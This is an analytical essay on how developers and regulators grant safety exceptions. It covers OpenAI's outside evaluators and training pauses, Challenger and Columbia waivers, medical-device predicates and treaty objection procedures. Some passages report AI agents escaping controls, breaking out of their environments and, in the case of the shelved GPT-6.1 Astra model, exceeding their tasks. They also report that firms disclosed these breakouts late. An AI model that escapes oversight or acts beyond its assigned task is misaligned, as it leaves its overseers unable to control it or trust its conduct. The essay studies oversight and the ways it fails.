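- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.

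Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers. This tells them far more than an outsider could learn from a published framework. But ITPro does not mention any power to stop a release. OpenAI can still decide whether its own exceptions are justified, though it would be harder to justify one on false grounds.

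An evaluator that works with several developers might also help with OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know what standards other labs keep. METR has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. If confidentiality agreements allowed, METR could say whether two companies' safeguards were comparable without revealing how they work.

OpenAI also wants a shared measure of progress and proposes thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't check them. A developer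 close to such a threshold could easily argue that it had not crossed it.

In late September, six companies made a voluntary pledge at the White House, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which also covers internal controls. The accord has no legal force. OpenAI cites its commitments under it as one reason for the agreements with evaluators.

### Incidents, rivals or regulators

In all these cases, the developer made the decision itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

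| Date | Decision | Reason given | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card | The release was experimental | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report; no known link |
| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes no safety report for GPT-4.1 | Not a frontier model | Other companies' reports were also late or missing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from its pre-release assessments | Terms of service and monitoring can address it | A draft of the EU Code moved the same way |
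| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders | They add little to the risk | No known imitation |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed protections | They apply only to more autonomous models | No known imitation |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Amodei called for a slower pace in September |
| September 2026 | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators | Safety work needs time to catch up | OpenAI matched the commitment |
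| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Security work; the model exceeded its tasks | Anthropic later delayed pretraining, citing no incident |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | A higher standard of safety | OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day |

Incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The company named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for acting in August, and it had no obvious commercial motive to stop its own training. Anthropic says no specific incident prompted its delay. But its models, like Meta's, had also been involved in incidents that year, so general alarm may have influenced the decision.

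The commitment to give evaluators access is the clearest case of one company following another. Altman made his promise soon after Amodei's, and OpenAI published its post on shared limits on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Imitation can therefore spread restraint as well as exceptions. It doesn't explain OpenAI's August pause, which came before Amodei's first essay. Giving evaluators access was also probably easier for OpenAI to match than a training pause would have been.

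Regulators were also pressing OpenAI. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company after the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). California opened an investigation in September, and OpenAI named its four evaluators the same week the state sued it. ITPro concludes that political pressure made OpenAI act, but the passage it quotes says only that the work "also" supports the accord. Pressure may have affected when OpenAI acted and how much access it gave, but it is less likely to have produced the original promise in this form, because Altman made that promise before both the accord and the lawsuit.

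Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that are not obvious. This could also describe OpenAI. Its decision in August looks like a response to the breach and to its own threshold, but by then the company also had to consider what state prosecutors might do.

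### California's allegations against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

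According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. The state counts at least 80 incidents and accuses the company of obstructing the state's inquiries. No court has tested these allegations.

The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

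If OpenAI misled the public about its own controls, the same problem at other companies would not excuse it, though it would be reasonable to ask why the state has sued only OpenAI.

The state's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law. The allegation of deception depends partly on what OpenAI promised, so if the state wins on that point, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their safety promises, but also a reason to make vaguer ones. The nuisance claim gives them less reason to be vague, because it concerns the danger to the public.

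### Exceptions that nobody announces

Three companies made all these decisions over about twenty months, and most of the facts come from the companies themselves. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI firms often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents even when their significance is uncertain. A waiver, such as a manager's permission to skip a test, might never become public if it causes no incident.

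Companies also have more reason to announce restraint than a lapse. Suppose a developer pauses four times and privately waives a safeguard twelve times. If it announces every pause but only a quarter of the waivers become known, outsiders will count four pauses and three waivers. Journalists and watchdogs correct some of this imbalance by looking harder for lapses, but they can't report a waiver that leaves no trace outside the company.

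Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem. Its risk reports must cover any noteworthy departure, even a temporary one, from the safeguards it had described. Employees can report possible breaches anonymously, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer does not judge whether the resulting decisions were safe, and Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy.

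## Case reports from spaceflight and medical devices

Investigations after a disaster can reveal waivers that an organisation never announced. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) then reconstructed almost nine years of decisions about a rubber seal.

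### The O-rings, flight by flight

The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of steel segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary one to hold back the burning gas and a secondary one in case the primary failed. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

In a 1977 test the joints opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had predicted that they would close. The gap could keep the secondary ring from sealing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disputed the size of the gap, and the two sides still disagreed about it when Challenger flew.

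NASA required systems like this joint to survive a single failure. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the pressure rose, so the joint no longer met the requirement. NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Two officials told the commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied this. NASA's general policy allows a project to keep a part with no backup if technology, operations or cost rule out a redesign and someone documents why the part will not fail. But several managers continued to rely on the secondary ring, believing it would work in all but the worst cases, even though NASA had issued the waiver because the ring might not work.

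| Launch | Damage to the O-rings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion in flight, 0.053 inches deep | No mention at the review before the next flight |
| April 1983 | Signs of heat in both nozzle joints | No mention at the review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | "Acceptable", up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| April and August 1984 | Erosion on both flights | Flights continue while Thiokol studies the cause |
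| January 1985 | Soot past primary rings; first sign of heat on a secondary ring | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April to June 1985, three flights | Erosion on all three; on one, a primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches | Launch constraint from July |
| July 1985 to 12 January 1986, six flights | Erosion, soot or signs of heat on five | Six waivers |
| 28 January 1986 | A joint in the right booster fails | No record of a waiver |

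Engineers gave reasons at each step. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. This margin of only about 5% replaced a design standard that allowed no erosion. A year later a ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum, which was too low because Thiokol had assumed that the primary ring would seal.

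A safety check made the problem worse. To check that the rings would seal, technicians blew air into each joint, and over time they raised the pressure so that the insulating putty could not hide a leak. The air also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas through to the rings. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints (where the nozzle meets the rocket casing) went up in two steps, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Both organisations knew the test could contribute to erosion, but accepted this because they wanted proof that the joint was tight.

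In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint because of damage to the boosters. By Marshall's own definition, the constraint should have blocked every launch until somebody solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for each launch that followed. He told the commission that the constraint required his team to "address" the latest damage before a launch by checking that it was still within their experience, so in practice it led to a review instead of stopping flights.

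That December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. A Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, requested the closure although his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but the tracking staff mistakenly entered the problem as closed on 23 January. Five days later Challenger flew with no constraint on record. Mulloy's constraint had covered only the nozzle joint. The joint that failed was between two booster segments, where damage had never led to a recorded constraint.

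Challenger's O-rings were at 31°F on the morning of its final launch, 22 degrees colder than on any previous shuttle flight. Managers discussing the cold the night before had compared only the flights with damage, which showed no pattern. The pattern is clear when the undamaged flights are included. Joints between booster segments had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If the seven flights with damage had been distributed at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 300.

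### The normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated whether the Challenger launch decision involved misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that she examined in depth the three most controversial rule violations in the commission's report. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that these actions had been within NASA's rules, which allowed waivers. She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people who work together repeatedly reinterpret a sign of danger as acceptable until they no longer see it as a departure from the standard.

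Heavier penalties can deter deliberate rule-breakers, who know the rule, weigh the gain against the risk of detection, and usually hide the breach. Penalties do much less to prevent normalisation, because the people involved believe they are complying and will readily put their reasons in writing. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. He said the agency lowered its standards a little "because we got away with it last time".

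The commission was harsher than Vaughan. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, it concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to tell senior officials. There is some evidence for both views. Thiokol presented the erosion at one formal review after another, which suggests it was not trying to conceal a breach. But in February 1985 an 18-page analysis was reduced to a one-page chart before it reached NASA headquarters, and the chart left out the effect of cold. Senior managers apparently never heard about the launch constraint either, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to the level above. Normalisation explains why engineers accepted the damage better than it explains why their superiors heard so little about it.

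### Columbia and the pile of waivers

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after insulating foam from its fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA had tolerated the strikes without sufficient engineering justification. According to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003), the board examined the "normalization of deviance" in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

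By then NASA had 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in systems whose failure could destroy the shuttle, twice as many as when Challenger flew, according to a Florida Today count cited in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*. A manager who spent half an hour on each would need about 21 working weeks to read them all. After the accident NASA removed many of them. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said that this had cleared away out-of-date paperwork and that the remaining waivers would keep attention on real problems. If he was right, part of the danger was that the obsolete waivers had made the serious ones hard to find.

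A high number of waivers does not prove recklessness. A member of the Columbia board told Time that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. Accident reports cannot show how dangerous waivers generally are, because investigators rarely examine organisations where nothing went wrong. Suppose 1,000 projects grant repeated waivers and ten end in disaster. Investigators would find repeated waivers in all ten but would not examine the other 990. To learn whether waivers raise the risk, they would need to examine those 990 as well and find out how often projects without waivers fail. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a memo that looks like an obvious warning after an accident may have been one of hundreds at the time.

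We can learn more about reviewers from the history of the shuttle programme. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA created an office in 1986, but much of the safety staff's funding still came from the programmes they were checking. Government auditors criticised this in 1990, and the Columbia board found the same problem 13 years later. In 1999 an assessment team had also warned that the programme was using past success to justify more risk, and that its system for tracking waivers was deficient. NASA received several correct warnings but kept the power to decide its own exceptions.

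### Medical devices that resemble earlier ones

Medical devices allow a better comparison, because regulators also keep records of products that never failed. Under a 1976 American law, the most dangerous devices were supposed to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data. Under the easier 510(k) process, a manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on the market. The law let some high-risk devices use the 510(k) process temporarily. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) reports that 19 types were still using it at the end of 2012.

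Finding that a medical device is equivalent to its predicate, the older device it is compared with, does not establish that either is safe. Comparing an AI model with a rival's has the same limitation. The predicate may itself have reached the market because it resembled an older device, in a chain of comparisons going back to devices sold before 1976. Manufacturers could even cite a device that its maker had recalled, as long as the recall was voluntary.

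Ardaugh and colleagues traced one such chain from the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were having to replace it unusually often. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales put the rate of repeat surgery within five years at about 13%, more than four times the average for hip replacements, and DePuy recalled the implant worldwide.

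The ASR XL's chain of predicates went back to three metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using those hips because they failed much more often than others, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), an article from a society for regulatory professionals. The ASR XL also combined features that had appeared only separately in its predicates, which Ardaugh and colleagues called a "split predicate".

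Small differences could have produced the same result without the poor starting point or the untested combination. If each new device failed 5% more often than its predicate, the failure rate after 30 generations would be about 4.3 times the original (1.05^30), roughly the ratio between the failure rates of the ASR XL and the average hip. In the actual case, those two faults probably mattered more than gradual drift.

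Like hip implants, many surgical meshes descend from devices backed by weak evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) identified 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were older than the 1976 law and six had no public summary. The summaries of the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and none contained clinical data. In 2004 the FDA cleared a Biomet hip system whose summary has "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing.

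The EU's Code of Practice for AI has a similar weakness because it lets some models from before July 2025 serve as a reference for safety, much as hip implants from before 1976 did.

### Recalled predecessors and later recalls

In January 2023 the medical journal JAMA published two studies of predicates. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined all 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) process that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves that class for defects with a high probability of serious harm or death. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had a predicate with its own Class I recall.

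That percentage alone would not show that recalled predicates are dangerous, just as finding waivers behind ten disasters would not show that waivers are. The researchers therefore compared devices built on recalled predicates with matched controls. Devices built on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 11.4, and even the lower end of that interval is a large effect. Defects may pass from one device to the next, but some manufacturers may also have poor quality control, and matching can rarely remove every such difference.

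The second study, *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, looked at features of the applications. The University of Minnesota, where some of its authors work, reports that devices whose applications cited several predicates were more likely to be recalled. This is consistent with the case of the ASR XL, which relied on a split predicate.

### The case for the faster route

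The best defence of the 510(k) process is that requiring trials for every device would keep useful improvements from patients for years and favour the companies rich enough to pay for them. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, by Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), covers 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process between 2008 and 2023, about 3,000 a year. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, a co-author of the second JAMA study, still thinks the process "energizes innovation and competition", although she wants more guidance from the regulator.

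Class I recalls, the most serious kind, are also rare. Of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices in the study by Dhawan and colleagues, 11 (0.3%) had one. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found that the hazard of a high-risk recall was 7.3 times as high for devices with premarket approval as for 510(k) devices. This comparison makes the 510(k) route look safer than it is, because devices that need full approval tend to be more dangerous to begin with. But the low rate of Class I recalls suggests that the increased risk in the JAMA result is still small in absolute terms. If 0.3% were the ordinary risk for all 510(k) devices, multiplying it by 6.4 would give roughly 2%, so most descendants of recalled devices would still never have a Class I recall.

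Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm because somebody has to notice the problem first. Registries in Australia and Britain warned of problems with the ASR XL. Where nobody keeps such records, a low recall rate may partly reflect problems that went unnoticed.

The FDA had less discretion than its critics sometimes implied. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that in 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance on choosing better predicates and on when clinical data might be necessary.

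### Expiry dates, counts and a third key

The simplest way to keep an exception from outlasting the reasons for it is to give it an expiry date. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* suggests making clearances expire unless the manufacturer produces confirmatory data. A researcher interviewed by Healthcare Dive proposed that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the device still had no public clinical data or proof that it worked in practice.

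Challenger shows why the condition about new data matters. Each of Mulloy's waivers covered one flight, so in effect they expired, and he renewed them six times. An expiry date achieves little if the person who wants the exception can renew it with the old argument. None of the competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks has an expiry date.

Waiver renewals are also hard to police without a complete list. The Rogers Commission criticised a tracking system from which major problems could disappear, and the Columbia board was concerned about how many waivers there were. An AI developer could publish the number of waivers it has in force, their ages and their last review dates without revealing anything useful to an attacker. A rising total would give outsiders a reason to ask whether the developer's models had become more dangerous, though it would not prove that they had.

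The Columbia board's main answer was an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not ..." said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, quoted by Warwick in the aviation magazine Flight International. A task force in 2002 had proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to every launch, so that it could stop a flight. The board considered this solution imperfect but agreed that somebody outside the programme needed such a power. None of OpenAI's outside evaluators is known to have a comparable power.

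A fixed reference standard would address drift between generations. Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the hip study, went further and called for randomised trials of all high-risk devices, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). Trials are expensive, but their required size depends on the comparison used. Suppose 3% of patients with a standard hip need repeat surgery. A trial would need about 200,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new device is 5% worse (3.15%). If many such steps raised the rate to 13%, a trial comparing the latest device with the original standard would need only about 110 patients in each group. A regulator that compares each device only with the previous one is therefore looking for differences too small to detect in a trial of practical size.

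## Treaty records: exceptions a state grants itself

Under the whaling convention of 1946, the members meet as the International Whaling Commission and change the catch rules by a three-quarters majority. A state that objects within 90 days is not bound by the change. It need not give a reason, and its exemption lasts until it withdraws the objection, whereas NASA's managers had to sign a new waiver for every flight. Many fisheries treaties have a similar procedure.

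Drafters let states object to a limit and exempt themselves from it because the alternatives look worse. Few states would join a treaty that let other governments vote to shut down their fishing industry, and if every limit needed unanimous consent, the most reluctant member would set it. Suppose ten fleets each catch 10 tonnes and nine of them are willing to halve their catch. The total stays at 100 tonnes if the limit needs unanimous consent, but falls to 55 if the tenth fleet can opt out while the others cut back.

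The weakness is that an objecting state keeps fishing a stock that the others are protecting, which gives them a reason to object too. The whaling convention allows for this by giving the other governments extra time to decide whether to object once one has done so.

### Whaling: three ways around one moratorium

In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. The other three states that had voted against the moratorium (Brazil, Iceland and South Korea) did not object, and Peru soon withdrew its objection. So the extra time for objections did not set off a cascade of objections.

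Norway kept its objection. It stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season, resumed in 1993, and has since killed more than 15,000 minke whales. It sets its own quota using a method that the commission's scientists developed, which it has adjusted to allow larger catches. In recent years its whalers have caught only about half of that quota, so weak demand for whale meat probably limits the catch more than the quota does.

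Iceland missed the deadline to object to the moratorium, but it got another chance to opt out two decades later by rejoining the commission, which it had left in 1992. It rejoined in 2002 with a reservation, which is a statement a state makes on joining a treaty to exclude one of its provisions. Several members protested. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006 and has since taken about 1,000 fin whales and a smaller number of minkes.

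The United States pressured Japan into giving up its objection by threatening to cut Japanese access to American fishing grounds. Japan's commercial whaling ended by 1988. But in the 1987/88 season Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic under Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The article also requires the permit holder to process the whales as far as practicable, and Japan sold the meat.

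The International Court of Justice later compared Japan's research catches before and after the moratorium. Japan had killed 840 whales for research in the 31 years before it, or about 27 a year. Under its first Antarctic programme, Japan killed about 6,700 minke whales in 18 years, or about 370 a year. Including the North Pacific, Japan had taken more than 15,000 whales under research permits by 2019, a total similar in scale to Norway's catch under its objection.

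#### The court's test for research

Australia sued Japan in 2010 over the second Antarctic programme, JARPA II. In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, decided in March 2014, the court held by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's permits did not fall under Article VIII.

The court asked whether Japan's programme involved scientific research at all, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It did not ask whether Japan was sincere, or whether killing whales for science is good policy. The government that issues a permit has some discretion, but its own view alone cannot determine the purpose of the killing. The court also looked to Japan to explain the objective basis for its decisions. This test is more demanding than the one WTO panels apply to security measures.

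JARPA II passed the first part of the test and failed the second. Japan had given little thought to methods that do not kill whales, and had not properly explained its sample sizes. It planned to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. It killed no humpbacks, 18 fin whales in total, and far fewer minkes than planned in most seasons, yet it did not revise the programme's objectives. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and led to two peer-reviewed papers. The court ordered Japan to revoke the existing permits and issue no more under that programme.

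#### Where the claim went next

Japan stopped killing whales in the Antarctic for one season, then started a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In October 2015 it also excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. The court would therefore have had no jurisdiction over another Australian lawsuit of the same kind.

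In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, left at the end of June 2019, and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

At least for Japan, closing one route to an exception moved the claim to another. Research whaling began in the same season that commercial whaling was ending, at more than ten times the old annual rate, and it's hard to believe that scientific curiosity explains the timing. But the exception claimed also became smaller. Japan's last research programmes allowed it to take about 640 whales a year in the two oceans. Since 2019 it has taken roughly 300 a year, all in its own waters and none in the Antarctic. The ruling was only partly responsible for this decline, because protest ships had already disrupted the hunt and Japanese consumers had lost interest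 in the meat.

### The Northwest Atlantic and the *Estai*

One objection in the Northwest Atlantic led to gunfire. The regional fisheries organisation, NAFO, limited the total catch of Greenland halibut for 1995 to 27,000 tonnes. It gave Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400 tonnes, about 13% of the total, although Spanish and Portuguese trawlers had recently been taking most of the catch.

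The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. It had a real grievance, but it did not have to show this to anyone or stay within the overall limit. The EU's and Canada's quotas together came to 34,930 tonnes, or 129% of the limit for all members.

On 9 March 1995 Canadian officers chased the Spanish trawler *Estai* in international waters, fired warning shots, and seized it. Canada and the EU settled in April. The EU got more than its original 3,400 tonnes and accepted stricter enforcement, including an observer on every vessel. Spain took Canada to the International Court of Justice, but in 1998 the court found it had no jurisdiction because Canada had excluded such disputes in 1994, and no outside body ever ruled on the objection or the seizure.

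NAFO's members agreed on a reform in 2007, which took effect in 2017. An objector must now explain its reasons and describe the conservation measures it will take instead. A panel can review the objection, but its recommendations are not binding. By then a newer organisation in the South Pacific had adopted stricter rules on objections.

### The South Pacific: an objection with conditions

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation manages Chilean jack mackerel, among other species, under a convention that took effect in August 2012. FERU, a fisheries research unit at the University of British Columbia, describes its objection procedure as "ring-fenced". The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2018) and its Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Findings and Recommendations of the Review Panel* (2023) show how it works:

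1. The organisation's commission tries to reach consensus. If the chair considers that all efforts have failed, members can decide questions of substance by a three-quarters majority.
2. An outvoted member has 60 days from notification to object. The decision then does not bind it, but only to the extent of the objection.
3. The member must show that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it, "in form or in fact", or that it conflicts with the convention or related international law. No other ground is admissible.
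4. At the same time, the member must adopt an alternative measure that is equivalent in effect and starts on the same date.
5. A review panel examines both the grounds and the alternative. It usually has three members: the objector appoints one, the commission's chair appoints another, and the two sides agree on the panel's chair.
6. The panel must report within 45 days. The objector and the organisation share the cost.

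The exemption therefore starts before the review, but the objector's own alternative measure applies from the first day, so it is always under some limit. A claimant must also pay to opt out, in line with the recommendation drawn from the trade models, though lawyers' fees and a hearing in The Hague cost little compared with the value of a year's fishing.

#### Russia in 2013: a share of what was left

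The procedure faced its first test almost at once, when the stock was badly depleted. Annual catches had peaked at about five million tonnes in 1995, and by 2010 the spawning stock was down to an estimated 3% of its unfished level. For 2013 the commission limited the catch to 360,000 tonnes on the high seas and in Chile's waters. It divided this among its members but gave Russia no share.

Russia objected on 19 April, and the panel reported on 5 July that giving Russia no share was unjustifiable discrimination. The other members had already divided up the whole limit, so the panel did not award Russia a quota. Russia could fish only once catch data showed that the total was likely to stay below 360,000 tonnes, and it had to stop when the organisation reported that the fleets had reached the limit.

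Russia accepted the recommendations in August. The reported catch for the year was 353,123 tonnes, which was within the limit. In 2014 the commission gave Russia a quota of 13,445 tonnes, and Russia no longer needed an exception.

This remedy would still work if every state used it. The total catch would stay within the limit however many states fished under such a condition, provided that they reported their catches promptly and honestly.

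#### Ecuador in 2018: a weak case fails

Ecuador objected to its quota of 1,377 tonnes. It argued that a single vessel needed 6,500 tonnes to be profitable, and that by considering only past catches, the commission penalised a developing country without a high-seas fleet. Ecuador had also missed the 2017 meeting at which members fixed their percentage shares for several years, because of the aftermath of an earthquake.

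Ecuador's alternative measure would have taken the extra tonnes from what it called a "reserve" of 58,418 tonnes, the difference between the catch limit for the whole stock and the limit for the area the measure covered. The panel found that this was not a reserve, because the members had set the tonnage aside for catches in Peru's and Ecuador's own waters. Using it on the high seas could therefore have increased the total catch.

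Ecuador lost on every point. The panel held that the commission has wide discretion in dividing the catch, and that a member alleging a conflict with the convention needs "compelling evidence". Ecuador's own history contradicted its claim about past catches, because it had received its first quota in 2015 without ever having fished for jack mackerel on the high seas. Ecuador also overestimated how long its quota would take to reach 6,500 tonnes. It said this would take around 25 years at the expected growth of about 17% a year, but with compound growth it would take about ten.

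The panel accepted that if the commission went on refusing Ecuador a larger share for many years without good reason, this might amount to discrimination. The panel also suggested ways to help, such as giving members with tiny quotas the first chance to take over other members' unused quotas.

Two years later Ecuador agreed to apply the measure in its own waters, and its share rose from 0.2391% to 1.2638% without reducing anyone else's. By 2022 this gave it 11,374 tonnes, well above the amount it had said it needed, though that figure now included its own waters. It transferred nearly all of it to other members and caught 5 tonnes. Conditions may have changed since 2018, but this makes the original claim of necessity look weaker.

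#### Russia in 2023: half of what it asked for

By 2023 the stock had recovered, and the argument was about how to divide a growing catch. The commission raised the limit for the whole stock by 20%, to 1,080,000 tonnes. It gave Chile a larger percentage and admitted three new members to the fishery with 1,100 tonnes each. To make up for this, it cut everyone else's percentage by the same proportion, about 7.9%. Thirteen members voted in favour, ten of which had caught little or no jack mackerel since 2017. China, Peru and Russia voted against.

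Russia's quota still rose, from 29,543 to 32,649 tonnes. Russia objected that its percentage had fallen without its consent and set itself a quota of 35,452 tonnes, the amount its old percentage would have given it. The European Union replied in its submission that Russia had not produced the compelling evidence the 2018 panel had called for.

The panel rejected most of Russia's case. It found that members can change one another's shares by vote, and it saw no proof that an equal cut for everyone was unfair in substance. But the members had spent only five days negotiating shares meant to last ten years, and had not explained why a uniform cut fitted the convention's criteria. The panel concluded that they had rushed and paid too little attention to Russia's interests, and that this was unjustifiable procedural discrimination.

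It then allowed Russia 33,974 tonnes, which is Russia's 2022 quota plus 15%, the usual ceiling on annual increases. That was 1,325 tonnes more than the commission had given Russia, or 47% of the extra amount Russia wanted.

The remedy is easy to criticise because nobody knows what Russia would have received after a fairer negotiation, and the 15% rule was not designed to estimate this. It looks like a compromise. The EU had asked for a safer remedy, like the one from 2013, in which Russia could fish only what others left uncaught. If all nine members whose percentages fell had objected and received the same 15%, their quotas would have exceeded the commission's figures by about 10,600 tonnes, or 1.1% of the limit for the area. The panel relied partly on Russia's record of rarely catching its full quota, and it kept the overall limits binding on Russia.

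China had also objected, on 20 April, but withdrew its objection on 2 June, less than a week before the first written arguments were due. It didn't have to justify the withdrawal in public, so it is unclear whether the prospect of review deterred it. If it did, this was probably the procedure's most useful effect in the case.

### The regimes compared

| Procedure | Accepted grounds | Burden of proof | Substitute duty | Outside review | Speed |
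|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling objection | Any | None | None | None | No ruling |
| Whaling research permit | Scientific research | The state must explain why its programme is reasonable | None | Comments from the commission's scientists; a court, if it has jurisdiction | Almost four years in Australia's case |
| Northwest Atlantic, 1995 | Any | None | None | None | No ruling |
| Northwest Atlantic, since 2017 | Discrimination or conflict with the convention | The objector gives its reasons | It describes its alternative measures | A panel, if someone convenes it | Depends on whether there is a panel |
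| South Pacific | Discrimination or conflict with the convention and related law | On the objector, which needs strong evidence | An equivalent measure from the first day | Always, by a panel | 69 to 82 days from objection to findings |

The best part of the South Pacific rule is that a state exempting itself from a measure must adopt an equivalent one. Under the old Atlantic rule, the EU could replace a quota of 3,400 tonnes with one more than five times as large. In the South Pacific, Russia gave itself a quota in 2023 that was 9% above its official one, and the panel found even that too high. An equivalent-measure rule for AI would require a developer that changes its safeguards to preserve the level of protection they gave before, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause sets the minimum by a rival's safeguards.

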